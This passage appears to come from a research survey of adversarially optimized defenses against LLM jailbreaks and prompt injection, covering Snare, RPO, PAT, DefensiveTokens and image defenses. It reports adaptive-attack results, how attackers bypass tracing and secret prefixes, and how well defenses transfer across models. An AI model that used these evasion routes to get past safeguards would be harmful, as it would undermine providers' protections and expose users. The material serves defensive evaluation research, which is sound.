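- **Attraction:** max(0, T − P + 0.42), which makes the trap suffix look better to the attacker than the plain one.
- **Safety:** max(0, 2.0 − T), which keeps the harmful opening improbable even with the trap.
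- **False success:** max(0, N − T + 0.95), which makes the harmless reply more probable than the harmful opening.

Suppose P is 2.6, T is 2.1 and N is 1.0, so that all three terms are zero. Adding the trap token raises the probability of the harmful opening from 7% to 12%, which counts as progress in a search. But the model is now about three times as likely to give the harmless reply (37%) as the harmful opening. An attack that stops as soon as the model no longer refuses may therefore stop with only the harmless reply, which is useless to the attacker.

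Another term acts on the gradients that GCG uses to shortlist token swaps, making a trap token look like the best choice. The last term is the usual loss on ordinary instructions and answers, meant to preserve the model's general abilities. Snare trains on random suffixes instead of running an attack, because Du and colleagues do not want it to depend on one search method.

Snare sets two security goals for the trained model. Attack resilience means that the average jailbreak success rate stays below a small limit. Fingerprint traceability means that most successful jailbreaks have a trace score above a threshold, where the score is the share of the prompt's tokens that are trap tokens. The training terms do not guarantee either goal, so both must be tested in experiments.

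### Blocked and traced jailbreaks

Du and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B on 100 harmful questions with five suffix attacks: GCG; AutoDAN; Probe, a faster form of GCG; Transfer, which searches for suffixes that work on several models; and JSAA, which makes local changes to a long suffix and uses another model to judge the replies. GPT-4o classified each final reply as a successful jailbreak or not. Each attack's row below covers 300 attempts, and the last row combines all 1,500.

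| Attack | ASR, no defense | ASR with Snare | Jailbreaks traced | Untraced ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 35.3% | 3.0% | 4 of 9 | 1.7% |
| AutoDAN | 46.3% | 1.3% | 3 of 4 | 0.3% |
| Probe | 30.3% | 1.7% | 1 of 5 | 1.3% |
| Transfer | 69.3% | 30.3% | 91 of 91 | 0% |
| JSAA | 85.3% | 5.0% | 10 of 15 | 1.7% |
| All | 53.3% | 8.3% | 109 of 124 | 1.0% |

In the paper's main result, attack success fell from 0.53 to 0.01, but the lower figure excludes jailbreaks that Snare could trace. The model still gave harmful answers in 8.3% of attempts. Tracing prevents harm only if the provider checks for trap tokens before returning a reply and blocks the reply if it finds them. Snare uses the same 100 tokens for all users, so the fingerprint indicates that someone probably ran a suffix search, but the provider needs account records to identify that person.

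The overall tracing rate of 88% also depends heavily on Transfer, which accounts for 91 of the 109 traced jailbreaks. Snare traced 18 of the 33 jailbreaks (55%) from the other four attacks combined. The fingerprints are usually faint. The threshold is zero, so a single trap token marks a prompt. Raising it to 3% of the prompt's tokens would reduce the tracing rate to 4%.

Such a sensitive threshold could also flag ordinary users' prompts. On three sets of harmless text, Snare flagged an average of 0.23% of inputs for Qwen and Llama and 4.95% for Vicuna. Vicuna's tokenizer requires matching by spelling, which produces more accidental matches.

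Snare's main advantage over a separate safety classifier is that it uses much less memory and time. Two of the classifiers in the comparison, GuardReasoner and WildGuard, also reduced attack success to between 0% and 1%, but they needed about 16 to 29 gigabytes of memory and added 2 to 12 seconds per request, compared with 16 megabytes and almost no delay for Snare. Snare lowered general knowledge scores only slightly on Qwen and Llama, but Vicuna's MMLU score fell from 54.55% to 50.37%. The paper reports no test of over-refusal, which knowledge tests can miss, as R2D2 shows.

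The main test used the same questions as the training. To check whether Snare had memorized them, the researchers ran JSAA against Llama-3-8B on 520 AdvBench questions. JSAA succeeded on 0.19% of them, compared with 96.92% without Snare, so memorization is unlikely to explain the result on that model.

### What Snare assumes about the search

The false-success trap works only if the attacker accepts any reply that is not a refusal. AutoDAN does, and with Snare, 96% to 100% of the replies it counted as successes were harmless. An attacker who reads the replies, or uses a judge model as JSAA does, would know to continue the attack.

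How much the other traps contribute is less clear. When GCG attacked Qwen, only 20% of the finished prompts contained a trap token, yet none of the attacks succeeded. Du and colleagues then let the attacker exclude trap tokens from the search. With all 100 excluded, trap tokens appeared in 1% of prompts, and the attacks still failed. Snare's resistance to GCG therefore cannot depend mainly on drawing the search to those tokens.

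Ordinary refusal training does not explain Snare's effect either. Refusal training with the same questions and adapter settings left AutoDAN's success rate on Qwen at 62%, compared with 61% without a defense, while Snare reduced it to zero. The researchers attribute the effect to a more rugged loss surface, on which the search keeps changing direction. Extending GCG from 1,000 to 4,000 steps lowered the attacker's average loss from 1.19 to 0.95 but produced no jailbreak, so a better search might still succeed. All of these tests with an informed attacker used GCG on Qwen, where GCG had succeeded only 28% of the time before the defense. JSAA had succeeded 94% of the time and Transfer 89%, so either would have been a harder test.

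Tracing also requires the attacker to search on the protected model and then send the result to the provider. If the weights are private, GCG cannot run directly because it needs gradients. If the weights are public, the attacker can run the finished prompt on their own computer, where the provider cannot trace it. An attacker could also search on a different model, whose weights would not lead the search to the traps. Du and colleagues found that suffixes optimized on the original version of a model stopped working on the version with Snare, so this risk is lower when the attacker has only the original.

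### Jailbreaks in ordinary language

An attacker who writes a role-play prompt or rephrases a request does not need a suffix search, so the trap tokens have no search to attract. Du and colleagues accordingly do not report tracing for such attacks. Successful ones are likely to look like normal prompts.

The trained weights still offer some resistance. Averaged over the three models, attack success fell from 38% to 4% for hand-written jailbreaks, from 17% to 6% for PAIR, and from 41% to 8% for DrAttack, which substitutes words and restructures sentences. The protection was weakest on Qwen, where success fell from 56% to 21% for DrAttack and from 14% to 10% for PAIR. The PAIR test used only three parallel conversations of three rounds each, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

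## What happens when the attacker knows the defense

Many of the low attack success rates in earlier sections come from attacks that did not account for the defense. The RPO, PAT and DefensiveTokens papers also report adaptive attacks, which searched with the defensive input in place and succeeded between 0% and 73.6% of the time. Later work on RPO showed that a low rate may be weak evidence that a defense is robust.

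### RPO's own test and a stronger one

Zhou and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR with the RPO suffix already in the prompt. On Vicuna-13B, PAIR's success rate on JailbreakBench rose from 16% to 20% and GCG's from 0% to 1%. Without a defense, PAIR succeeded 82% of the time and GCG 58%. On Llama-2-7B, both stayed at 0% with the suffix. PAIR could get the model to agree to a request, but the replies that followed were harmless or irrelevant. PAIR's increase on Vicuna was four requests out of 100, which could be chance.

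In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attack success rates of 98% and 96% against RPO on HarmBench. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain the result. They give no matching rate for the model without the suffix, but even if every attack had succeeded on that model, the suffix would have stopped only 2% to 4% of them.

The earlier test could not have revealed this, because a test measures only the attacks that someone tries:

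highest ASR among the attacks tried ≤ highest ASR among all possible attacks

If three attacks succeed 0%, 1% and 20% of the time, the model's vulnerability is at least 20%, and a later attack that succeeds 98% of the time does not contradict those results. A low success rate therefore means more when the testers tried harder to break the defense. Zhou and colleagues tested RPO with two standard attacks that had already been used to train it. Among the rival defenses, they designed a special attack only for a filter that blocks improbable text. That attack, a version of GCG that favors more probable text, raised the success rate on Vicuna from 1% to 14%. They designed no such attack for RPO and changed only what the search had to overcome.

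The result on Llama-2 is weaker evidence still. Both attacks rarely succeeded on that model even without the suffix, so neither was strong enough to expose a flaw in the defense.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who has ample computing power and adapts the search to the defense. One of their two attacks on RPO was a form of GCG, so the suffix is weak even against a kind of attack included in its training. The two groups used different sets of harmful requests and possibly different models, so greater effort may not explain the whole gap between 1% and 96%. Zhou and colleagues had warned that publishing RPO might lead to attacks that could break it.

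RPO was the only optimized input among the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested. Attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the others, although the developers of most of the twelve had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

### PAT and the value of secrecy

Mo and colleagues repeated four of their attacks on PAT, this time assuming that the attacker had both the model's weights and the defense.

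| Attack | Vicuna-7B, no defense | PAT, unknown to attacker | PAT, known to attacker | Llama-2-7B, no defense | PAT, unknown to attacker | PAT, known to attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% | 36% | 0% | 12% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% | 20% | 2% | 9% |
| PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% | 60% | 1% | 15% |
| TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% | 47% | 1% | 13% |
| Average | 74.5% | 2.3% | 24.8% | 40.8% | 1.0% | 12.3% |

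Knowing the prefix made attacks 11 to 12 times as successful on average. The prefix still lowered the average success rate by about two thirds on both models, which Mo and colleagues take as evidence of reliable robustness. But the test used the same four attacks as before, so the result has the same limit as RPO's. A search designed for PAT might do much better.

The table also shows how much PAT depends on the secrecy that its developers count on. Security researchers usually avoid relying on secrecy, following Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle for military ciphers that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The principle does allow for a secret key if its owner can easily change it.

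A defensive prefix might serve as such a key, since a provider could prepare many prefixes and switch between them. This would help only if an attack tuned to one prefix failed against the others. Prefixes optimized by the same search to produce the same refusals may well share weaknesses. Attacking one prefix and replaying the successful attacks against ten others would test whether they do.

Some evidence suggests that attackers can succeed without knowing how a defense works, although knowing helps. MELON, a defense against prompt injection, runs a model twice and looks for suspicious tool calls that occur both times. Nasr and colleagues beat it 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B using a search without any information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with full information.

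### Optimized injections against DefensiveTokens

Chen and colleagues gave the attacker the model's weights and the embeddings of the five defensive tokens, and used GCG to strengthen the AlpacaFarm injections. The tokens reduced the average attack success rate from 95.2% to 48.8%. The same tokens had reduced the success rate of hand-written injections on the same tasks to 1.7%.

| Defense | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Falcon3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Average |
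|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 96.2% | 94.2% | 95.7% | 95.2% |
| Reminder | 96.6% | 97.1% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Sandwich | 100% | 100% | 99.0% | 100% | 99.8% |
| TextGrad | 31.6% | 92.8% | 70.8% | 82.6% | 69.5% |
| DefensiveTokens | 37.5% | 24.6% | 59.4% | 73.6% | 48.8% |
| StruQ, LoRA | 4.8% | 10.1% | 73.1% | 65.4% | 38.4% |
| StruQ, all weights | 2.9% | 17.3% | 48.8% | 46.2% | 28.8% |
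| SecAlign, LoRA | 1.9% | 1.0% | 81.7% | 64.9% | 37.4% |

The two hand-written prompts gave no protection. Fine-tuning did better than the tokens on average, but the results varied widely between models. On the two Llama models, SecAlign stopped nearly every attack, while 25% to 38% succeeded against the tokens. On Falcon, the tokens did better than both LoRA methods, although more than half of the attacks still succeeded. On Qwen, all three fine-tuning methods did better than the tokens. On these figures, fine-tuning is the better choice for a provider that runs a Llama model and expects optimized injections, but no method in the table is safe for Falcon or Qwen.

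An attacker who has the weights and the embeddings can do more than one who can only plant text on a web page. Even so, the attack success rates may be too low. Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, also trying to make the model output a fixed phrase, and succeeded in every case. DefensiveTokens use StruQ's loss and training data, so an equally strong attack could plausibly defeat them too. Nasr and colleagues did not test the tokens, although Nicholas Carlini and Chawin Sitawarin worked on both papers.

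The results of Nasr and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning is not a general solution. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents that use tools, fixed injections succeeded against it 5% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. They argue that training gives meaningful robustness only if it includes a search for new attacks, and then only against the kinds of attack it searches for. RPO and PAT search for new attacks during optimization, whereas DefensiveTokens are trained on a fixed set of injections.

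### Image defenses

Developers of image defenses have published much less about attackers who know the defense. Oh and colleagues assume that only developers and administrators can see UniGuard's final prompt. They report no test in which an attacker optimized an image with the protective noise in place. They also tried images of random noise, which succeeded 12.43% of the time with the defense, about half the rate for optimized images. Because random noise is a weaker attack, this result doesn't show how well UniGuard would resist a better-informed one.

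UniGuard's reliance on secrecy is especially concerning because the defense adds the same noise to every image. An attacker who knew the noise could largely compensate for it before uploading an image, except where pixel values reach their limits. AsD makes this harder by putting its pattern at a random position, but its main results don't show how often attacks succeed when the attacker optimizes an image over many possible positions. Randomness alone may not be enough, since random noise gave no protection against a fully informed attacker in tests by Malik and colleagues.

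For DAVSP, Zhang and colleagues exclude white-box attackers. This might be reasonable for a provider that keeps its model's weights private, but anyone can download LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, the models in their main tests. If a company offers such a model with a learned border, an attacker can compute gradients on a private copy and then send the finished image to the company. The border is the only part the attacker lacks, and it is the same for every user. With LLaVA-1.5, the attacker also controls 228,528 color values in the picture inside the border, about twice the defender's 110,160 in the border itself. It is unknown whether the border would still work against an image optimized with it in place.

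The table below compares what the developers of each defense tested.

| Defense | Attacks in the developers' tests | ASR when the attacker knew the defense |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | GCG and PAIR, with the suffix in place | 0% to 20%; later 96% and 98% (Nasr and colleagues) |
| PAT | GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, with the prefix in place | 9% to 37% |
| DefensiveTokens | GCG, with the embeddings in place | 24.6% to 73.6% |
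| DRO | Plain requests and reused GCG suffixes | No figure in the main results |
| Safety Operator | Plain requests | Not measured |
| DDPO | Nine types of jailbreak | Not measured |
| UniGuard | Images from an existing attack | Not measured |
| AsD | Typographic images and perturbations | No figure in the main results |
| DAVSP | Typographic images and perturbations | White-box attackers excluded |
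| Security Tensors | Fixed sets of harmful queries | No figure in the main results |

The defenses with the worst figures in the last column are the ones whose developers, or other researchers, looked for this kind of failure, so these defenses are not necessarily the weakest.

### When the defense supplies the refusal wording

A defense can also look stronger than it is because of how researchers count refusals. Some scoring programs treat a reply as safe if it contains a word such as "harmful". Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 60 of 100 requests, with or without a safety prompt. If the prompt leads the model to begin 30 of those answers with "This request is not harmful", the measured attack success rate falls from 60% to 30%.

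Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (June 2026) measured this kind of echo in *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, using records of their earlier experiments. They had given harmless questions about images to eight vision-language models in seven setups: one without a defense and six with hand-written safety prompts, random image noise or both. Each combination of model and setup produced 500 replies, for a total of 28,000. The keyword rule marked 7,532 of them as refusals. A language model judged nearly all of the marked replies and a tenth of the others. From those judgments, they estimated that there were about 138 real refusals, or 0.52%, which means the keyword rule had counted about 55 times as many refusals as there were.

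Most of the error came from one safety prompt, which told the model to reason step by step about whether a request was harmful, illegal or unethical. Setups with this prompt accounted for 90% of the replies that the keyword rule had marked but the judge classified as ordinary answers, and 96% of those replies matched the prompt's wording. The error therefore differed between defenses, so keyword scores are a poor way to compare them.

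The echo counts against a defense on harmless questions, where it looks like over-refusal, but in its favor on harmful requests. A combination of two safety prompts raised the keyword safety score in 27 of 32 comparisons on harmful requests, but Nutfullin and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from echoed words and how much from real refusals. They also had the judge reread 246 replies to harmful prompts, not chosen at random. It rated 43 harmful, including 13 that the keyword rule had missed. The rule also labeled 42 replies harmful that the judge did not, so the rule can err in either direction.

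The judge was a single model that received only the start of each reply, without the question. It judged 580 replies twice, and its verdicts on whether a reply was a refusal agreed 95.3% of the time. It was much less consistent on the few replies it labeled as refusals at least once. The exact number of refusals is therefore uncertain, but the judge would have had to miss nearly all of them for its errors to explain a 55-fold gap.

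None of the prompts in this audit were optimized. Among the optimized defenses, PAT seems the most exposed to the problem, because its results for GCG and AutoDAN come from counting refusal phrases. If Mo and colleagues scored the informed attacks the same way, the true rates for GCG and AutoDAN could be higher than those in the table. Having people or a judge model read the saved replies would settle this without new attacks.

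The evaluation of DefensiveTokens has a different scoring problem. Chen and colleagues counted an AlpacaFarm injection as successful only if the reply began with the attacker's word, so a successful injection would be scored as a failure if any text came before that word.

### Raising the attacker's cost

A defense that a determined attacker can beat may still be useful if it makes attacks slower or more expensive. Nasr and colleagues deliberately studied only whether each defense broke, not how hard it was to break, so their 98% attack success rate against RPO does not show whether RPO has this benefit.

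PAT's results offer some indirect support. If every run of an attack on Vicuna had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need 1.3 runs on average without a defense, 4 against a known prefix and 44 against a hidden one. Real requests differ in difficulty, and some might never succeed, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest that an attacker who learned the prefix would avoid most of the extra runs.

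Counting the queries an attacker needs would be more direct. Nasr and colleagues did this for several defenses against prompt injection, allowing an automated search up to 800 queries per AgentDojo scenario. The table includes PIGuard, a separate classifier that tries to detect injections. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Model and defense | ASR | Median queries to first success | Tasks completed |
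|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| with sandwich | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| with PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| with PIGuard | 61% | 45 | 31% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| with PIGuard | 64% | 93 | 38% |

The sandwich defense, which repeats the user's task, raised the median number of queries an attacker needed by one. Fine-tuning had a larger effect, raising the median from 14 queries for the ordinary Llama model to 37 for Meta SecAlign. The success rate fell by only four percentage points, so it would miss most of this benefit if reported alone. The medians exclude scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they understate the attacker's effort where a defense blocked some attacks completely.

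The sandwich defense did not consistently make models harder for people to attack either. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who did not know whether a defense was in place. Adding the sandwich lowered the share of successful submissions on two of six models, raised it on three and left it unchanged on one. These results are noisy because the comparison used only one scenario per model and participants differed in skill and effort.

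An automated attacker can send 93 queries quickly, so the extra queries matter mainly if the provider notices the failed attempts and suspends the account, or if each attempt carries some other risk. Snare's traps are meant to make such searches easier to recognize. To show that RPO or PAT forces an attacker to use more queries, researchers would need to run the same informed search on the same model with and without the defensive string, and report the success rate after 10, 100 and 1,000 queries. If the attacker has the model's weights, computing time would be a better measure for DefensiveTokens, because the search can run on the attacker's own machines.

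Adversarially optimized inputs also protect against people who copy published jailbreaks. Tests with fixed attacks measure this protection, and RPO and PAT did well on many of them. The value of this protection depends on what share of real attempts reuse known attacks, which a provider could estimate from its logs.

### One layer of several

Zhou and colleagues suggest combining defenses into broader systems, and Oh and colleagues warn against relying on any single one. The benefit of a second layer depends on whether the same attacks get past both. If each layer lets through 20% of attacks, 4% get past both when the failures are unrelated, but 20% do when the same attacks beat both layers. An informed attacker searches for attacks that beat both, so multiplying the two rates can make the combination look much safer than it is.

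On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 61% of the time against the ordinary Llama model with the PIGuard classifier and 64% of the time against the fine-tuned Meta SecAlign with the same classifier. Adding fine-tuning to the classifier therefore did not make attacks succeed less often, but it did double the median number of queries, from 45 to 93. Nasr and colleagues conclude that stacking more detectors does not solve the underlying problem, but that detectors can still block some unsophisticated attacks. PIGuard also reduced each model's completion rate on ordinary tasks by more than 40%, which many providers would consider too large a loss.

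A short defensive string takes much less compute than a classifier, so it could be worth using even if it adds only a little protection. Measuring that protection requires an informed attack on the complete system, with and without the string. The attacker must be able to search for new attacks after the string is added or removed, because replaying old attacks would measure only how well those attacks survive the change.

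## Whether a defensive input works on other models

A provider that rents a model usually cannot see its gradients, so it has to optimize the defensive input on a model it can download and hope that the input also works on the rented one. Optimized strings can make attacks on other models much less successful, although ordinary written instructions have sometimes done nearly as well. Learned image patterns have transferred less well, and soft prompts seem to work only on models closely related to the one they were optimized on.

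### RPO's suffix on Vicuna and the GPT models

Zhou and colleagues optimized RPO's suffix on Llama-2-7B and used it unchanged on five other models. The table shows attack success rates without and with the suffix for Llama-2-7B and three of the others.

| Model | PAIR, JailbreakBench | PAIR, HarmBench | Six attacks, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (source) | 4% → 0% | 9.4% → 5.0% | 9.7% → 3.2% |
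| Vicuna-13B | 82% → 16% | 50.3% → 32.5% | 48.0% → 29.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% → 6% | 36.3% → 29.4% | 27.2% → 18.5% |
| GPT-4 | 50% → 6% | 33.8% → 31.2% | 19.2% → 15.7% |

The suffix reduced attack success much less on HarmBench than on JailbreakBench, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to unfamiliar attacks and requests. Unfamiliar attacks cannot be the whole reason, because the suffix was trained against PAIR and the gap appears there too. On GPT-4, it cut PAIR's success rate by 88% on JailbreakBench but by only 8% on HarmBench. The two benchmarks use different requests and judge models, and either could matter. Scoring the same replies with both judges would show how much of the gap comes from the judging.

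On HarmBench, the defense also helped less on models other than the source model. The average attack success rate fell by 67% on Llama-2, 38% on Vicuna, 32% on GPT-3.5 and 18% on GPT-4. Nearly two thirds of the drop on GPT-4 came from one attack, GCG. Across the other five attacks, the average fell only from 18.6% to 17.0%.

GCG strings are easy to disrupt. On JailbreakBench, GCG succeeded 34% of the time against GPT-3.5, and each of the five defenses tested cut this to 4% or less. An attacker cannot run GCG on GPT-3.5 directly, so the strings must have come from another model, which probably made them even more fragile.

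Hand-written jailbreaks were much harder to stop. With the suffix, their success rate fell only from 79% to 70% on Vicuna and from 58% to 45% on Qwen-1.5-14B. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the suffix has less effect on Vicuna because the model had little safety training.

The way RPO chooses its training attacks may also be responsible. Its search targets the most promising attack, and the role-play prompt never succeeded on the undefended Llama-2, so the search probably rarely selected it. If so, optimizing on a resistant model can leave out the attacks that weaker models are most vulnerable to.

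### PAT on closed models

Mo and colleagues optimized PAT's prefix on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together to make it transfer better. They then tested it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against the same five kinds of attack as before and compared it with the hand-written self-reminder.

| Model and defense | Average ASR | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 42.2% | 8.39 | 64.6% |
| with self-reminder | 6.4% | 5.57 | 54.6% |
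| with PAT | 2.6% | 8.06 | 60.8% |
| GPT-4 | 15.2% | 9.32 | 78.8% |
| with self-reminder | 4.2% | 6.28 | 75.2% |
| with PAT | 0.8% | 8.77 | 77.3% |

The self-reminder achieved most of PAT's reduction in attack success. PAT's larger advantage was in ordinary conversation, where the self-reminder lowered MT-Bench scores by about a third and PAT lowered them by 4% to 6%. The GCG and AutoDAN strings came from Vicuna models without the prefix, so those two tests measured resistance to copied attacks.

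The same prefix also worked against hand-written jailbreaks. On GPT-3.5, Base64-encoded requests succeeded 32% of the time without a defense, 13% with the self-reminder and 2% with PAT. Mo and colleagues conjecture that the prefix transfers better to unusual encodings and languages because it is gibberish rather than English. The two defenses did about equally well against three other hand-written attacks, which used neither an encoding nor another language.

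Prefixes also transferred among four open models. One made on Llama-3-8B lowered GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 92% to 2%, close to the 1% with Vicuna's own prefix. Each prefix generally worked best on the model it was made on. Transfer was better between Llama-2 and Llama-3 than between other pairs, perhaps because those two have similar designs and training data.

### Why learned vectors stay with one model

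A provider can type the same words into any language model. Each model looks up its own embeddings for the words, which have similar effects across models because the models learn from similar text. A soft prompt instead supplies vectors directly, and these may not fit another model. For example, a vector of 4,096 numbers cannot be used in a model whose embeddings have 3,072. Even when the sizes match, the same vector can have a different meaning in another model.

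*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a vector that changes one model's output can fail to change another's, even when the two models give identical outputs for every input, because they may represent those inputs differently. For example, if a model's refusal score is w · a, where a is an activation and w is (1, 0), adding the vector (3, 0) to the activation raises the score by 3. A second model that stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, with w equal to (0, 1), gives every text the same score as the first, but adding (3, 0) to its activation doesn't change the score.

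In their general version, a random rotation separates the two models' representations. The best vector for the first model then keeps, on average, about this fraction of its strength in the second:

√(2 / πH)

where H is the number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, this is 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to be in the wrong direction as in the right one. Real models differ by more than a rotation, so the formula explains the problem without predicting exact results. It applies equally to attacks and defenses.

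The experiments used attacks rather than defensive inputs. Gupta and colleagues trained soft prompts of 80 vectors to make one model comply with harmful requests, then inserted them into other models with embeddings of the same size. The prompts mostly had no effect on those models, but they transferred among 13 versions of one 3-billion-weight Llama-3 model that differed only in their fine-tuning. The average cosine similarity between activations was above 0.9 for pairs of these versions and below 0.05 for independently developed models. The evidence is somewhat less certain because some of the soft prompts worked poorly even on the model they were trained on.

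DefensiveTokens might therefore still work after light fine-tuning of their model, but a provider that switches to another model would probably need to train new ones. Converting a soft prompt to text for use on another model would not help, because the nearest words to DRO's vectors were usually the hand-written prompt it started from, so the conversion would remove the improvement.

### Learned image patterns on new models

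Like text, a learned image pattern can be given to any model that accepts that type of input, but it may not work there. Zhang and colleagues trained DAVSP's border on LLaVA-1.5-13B and tested it on three other models, each with the same written safety prompt. The figures are the share of FigStep queries each model resisted, so higher is safer.

| Model | No defense | Written prompt | Prompt and border |
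|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (source) | 43.0% | 44.2% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 58.0% | 67.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.6% | 96.8% | 98.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 44.8% | 99.4% | 100% |

DeepSeek-VL is the most informative of the three models because a third of the attacks still succeeded with the written prompt. The border stopped only 15 more attacks out of 500, a difference that could be chance. It had stopped 200 on its source model. Zhang and colleagues also describe cases in which the border helped GPT-4o resist attacks, but individual cases do not give a success rate.

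UniGuard's results varied by model. Oh and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5 to make its noise and its optimized string. Together, the noise and string lowered attack success from 37.2% to 25.0% on MiniGPT-4 but barely changed it on InstructBLIP (59.8% without them, 59.4% with them). Of the tested defenses, UniGuard also had the lowest attack success rates on GPT-4o and Gemini Pro. There was little room for improvement on GPT-4o, since a filter had already blocked about 30% of the attack prompts and only about 10% of the rest succeeded.

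AsD has the best record of the three on other models, though much of its effect again comes from the written instruction. Li and colleagues made the pattern with CLIP's image encoder and used it on several other models. Below, "typographic" refers to images that combine a picture and a harmful phrase, and the results for these are averages over the eight plainly harmful categories.

| Model | Attack | No defense | Instruction alone | Instruction and pattern |
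|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | Typographic | 69.4% | 44.6% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Typographic | 55.3% | 15.5% | 6.2% |
| InstructBLIP | Typographic | 41.0% | 12.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Typographic | 50.1% | 18.5% | 14.4% |
| ShareGPT4V | Typographic | 52.2% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Perturbation | 78.0% | 25.6% | 20.0% |
| InstructBLIP | Perturbation | 33.3% | 1.3% | 0% |
| PaliGemma | Perturbation | 84.3% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

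On PaliGemma, the pattern stopped only four more attacks out of 400. That model uses a different image encoder, SigLIP, so a pattern tuned to CLIP may have little effect on it. On ShareGPT4V, the instruction alone stopped nearly every typographic attack. More attacks succeeded in the five less clearly harmful categories, where the pattern lowered the success rate from 62.6% to 53.9%.

The large gains on LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL depend on the judge, which was GPT-4 for the figures in the table. When Li and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 instead, adding the pattern to the instruction lowered attack success only from 3.3% to 3.1% on LLaVA-1.6 and from 0.9% to 0.2% on Qwen2.5-VL. Even a real gain on a new model would not prove that the pattern's meaning had transferred, because covering part of an image can interfere with an attack on any model.

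### Image attacks have the same difficulty

Attackers have also struggled to make an image optimized on one model work on another. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 open models. Each image jailbroke the model it was optimized on but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same image encoder or language model. An image optimized on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but still failed on the rest.

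Images transferred only between near-copies of the same model. Schaeffer and colleagues built models from the same starting weights and trained some of them on additional data. An image optimized on one of these models raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made on. Optimizing on eight of these models brought the score on most targets close to the maximum, but failed on a target whose connector (the part that passes image features to the language model) had gone through a separate first stage of training.

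Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that a search over images has too many options. By their rough count, there are at most about 10¹⁰⁰ possible GCG suffixes of 20 tokens, but about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images of 512 by 512 pixels. With so many options, the search can easily find an image that exploits quirks of the models used to optimize it. The same reasoning would apply to DAVSP's border, which has 110,160 adjustable color values, and would explain why it transferred worse than the short strings of RPO and PAT.

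Gupta and colleagues later found evidence for a different cause. The vision-language models they compared all represented images differently after the connector. When they bypassed the connector by optimizing the features that enter the language model, the attacks transferred. Optimizing these features also gives the search a lot of freedom, so freedom alone is unlikely to explain the earlier failures. Text attacks also avoid the connector. When a suffix optimized on two vision-language models was tested on 14 more, it succeeded up to 100% of the time on some and failed completely on others.

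Some image attacks don't depend on precise pixels. Typographic attacks worked on every undefended model Li and colleagues tested, because those models can read text in images. For the same reason, a plainly printed warning might transfer better than a learned pattern.

### Do these inputs strengthen a shared tendency to refuse?

Zhou and colleagues propose that the RPO suffix only strengthens an existing tendency to refuse. If so, that would explain why it can work on other models, since most chat models have had refusal training.

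Research on attacks makes it plausible that a defensive input would work on other models. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models. They measured the similarity of two models by checking whether both place the same harmless prompts close together. For each harmless prompt, they listed its 100 nearest neighbors in each model, then divided the number of neighbors on both lists by the number of distinct neighbors across the two lists. Jailbreaks that worked strongly on one model were more likely to work on another when the models were similar, and no very similar pair had weak transfer.

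Angell and colleagues also trained models to imitate another model's answers to harmless requests. This made the two models more similar, and jailbreaks then transferred better between them, so similarity seems to be a cause of transfer. A defender could try the same approach by training an open model on a rented model's ordinary answers and then optimizing a defensive string on the open model, but the experiments tested only attacks.

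If the suffix strengthens an existing tendency to refuse, it should do little for a model with hardly any refusal training. The evidence is mixed. Hand-written jailbreaks still usually worked on Vicuna when the suffix was added, and in tests by Obidov and colleagues, RPO and PAT barely helped OpenChat and DeepSeek-7B, which had little resistance of their own. But one of the suffix's largest improvements was on Vicuna, against PAIR. Vicuna may not be a clear test, because its developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations, which include refusals.

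A better test would be to start with a model without refusal training, add the training gradually, and measure the effect of the same string at each stage. The effect should be close to zero at first and then grow. Researchers could also remove the refusal direction from a trained model's activations. If the string still stopped attacks, it would have to work in some other way.

The HarmBench results suggest that another mechanism plays a part. A stronger tendency to refuse should help against many kinds of attack, but on GPT-4 the suffix mostly helped against GCG. GCG's attack strings are fragile, and any twenty extra tokens between the string and the model's reply might be enough to disrupt the attack.

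The explanation also predicts that a plain safety instruction should transfer about as well as an optimized string, because both would act on the same tendency. Existing comparisons are only approximate:

| Target and attack | No defense | Hand-written text | String optimized elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
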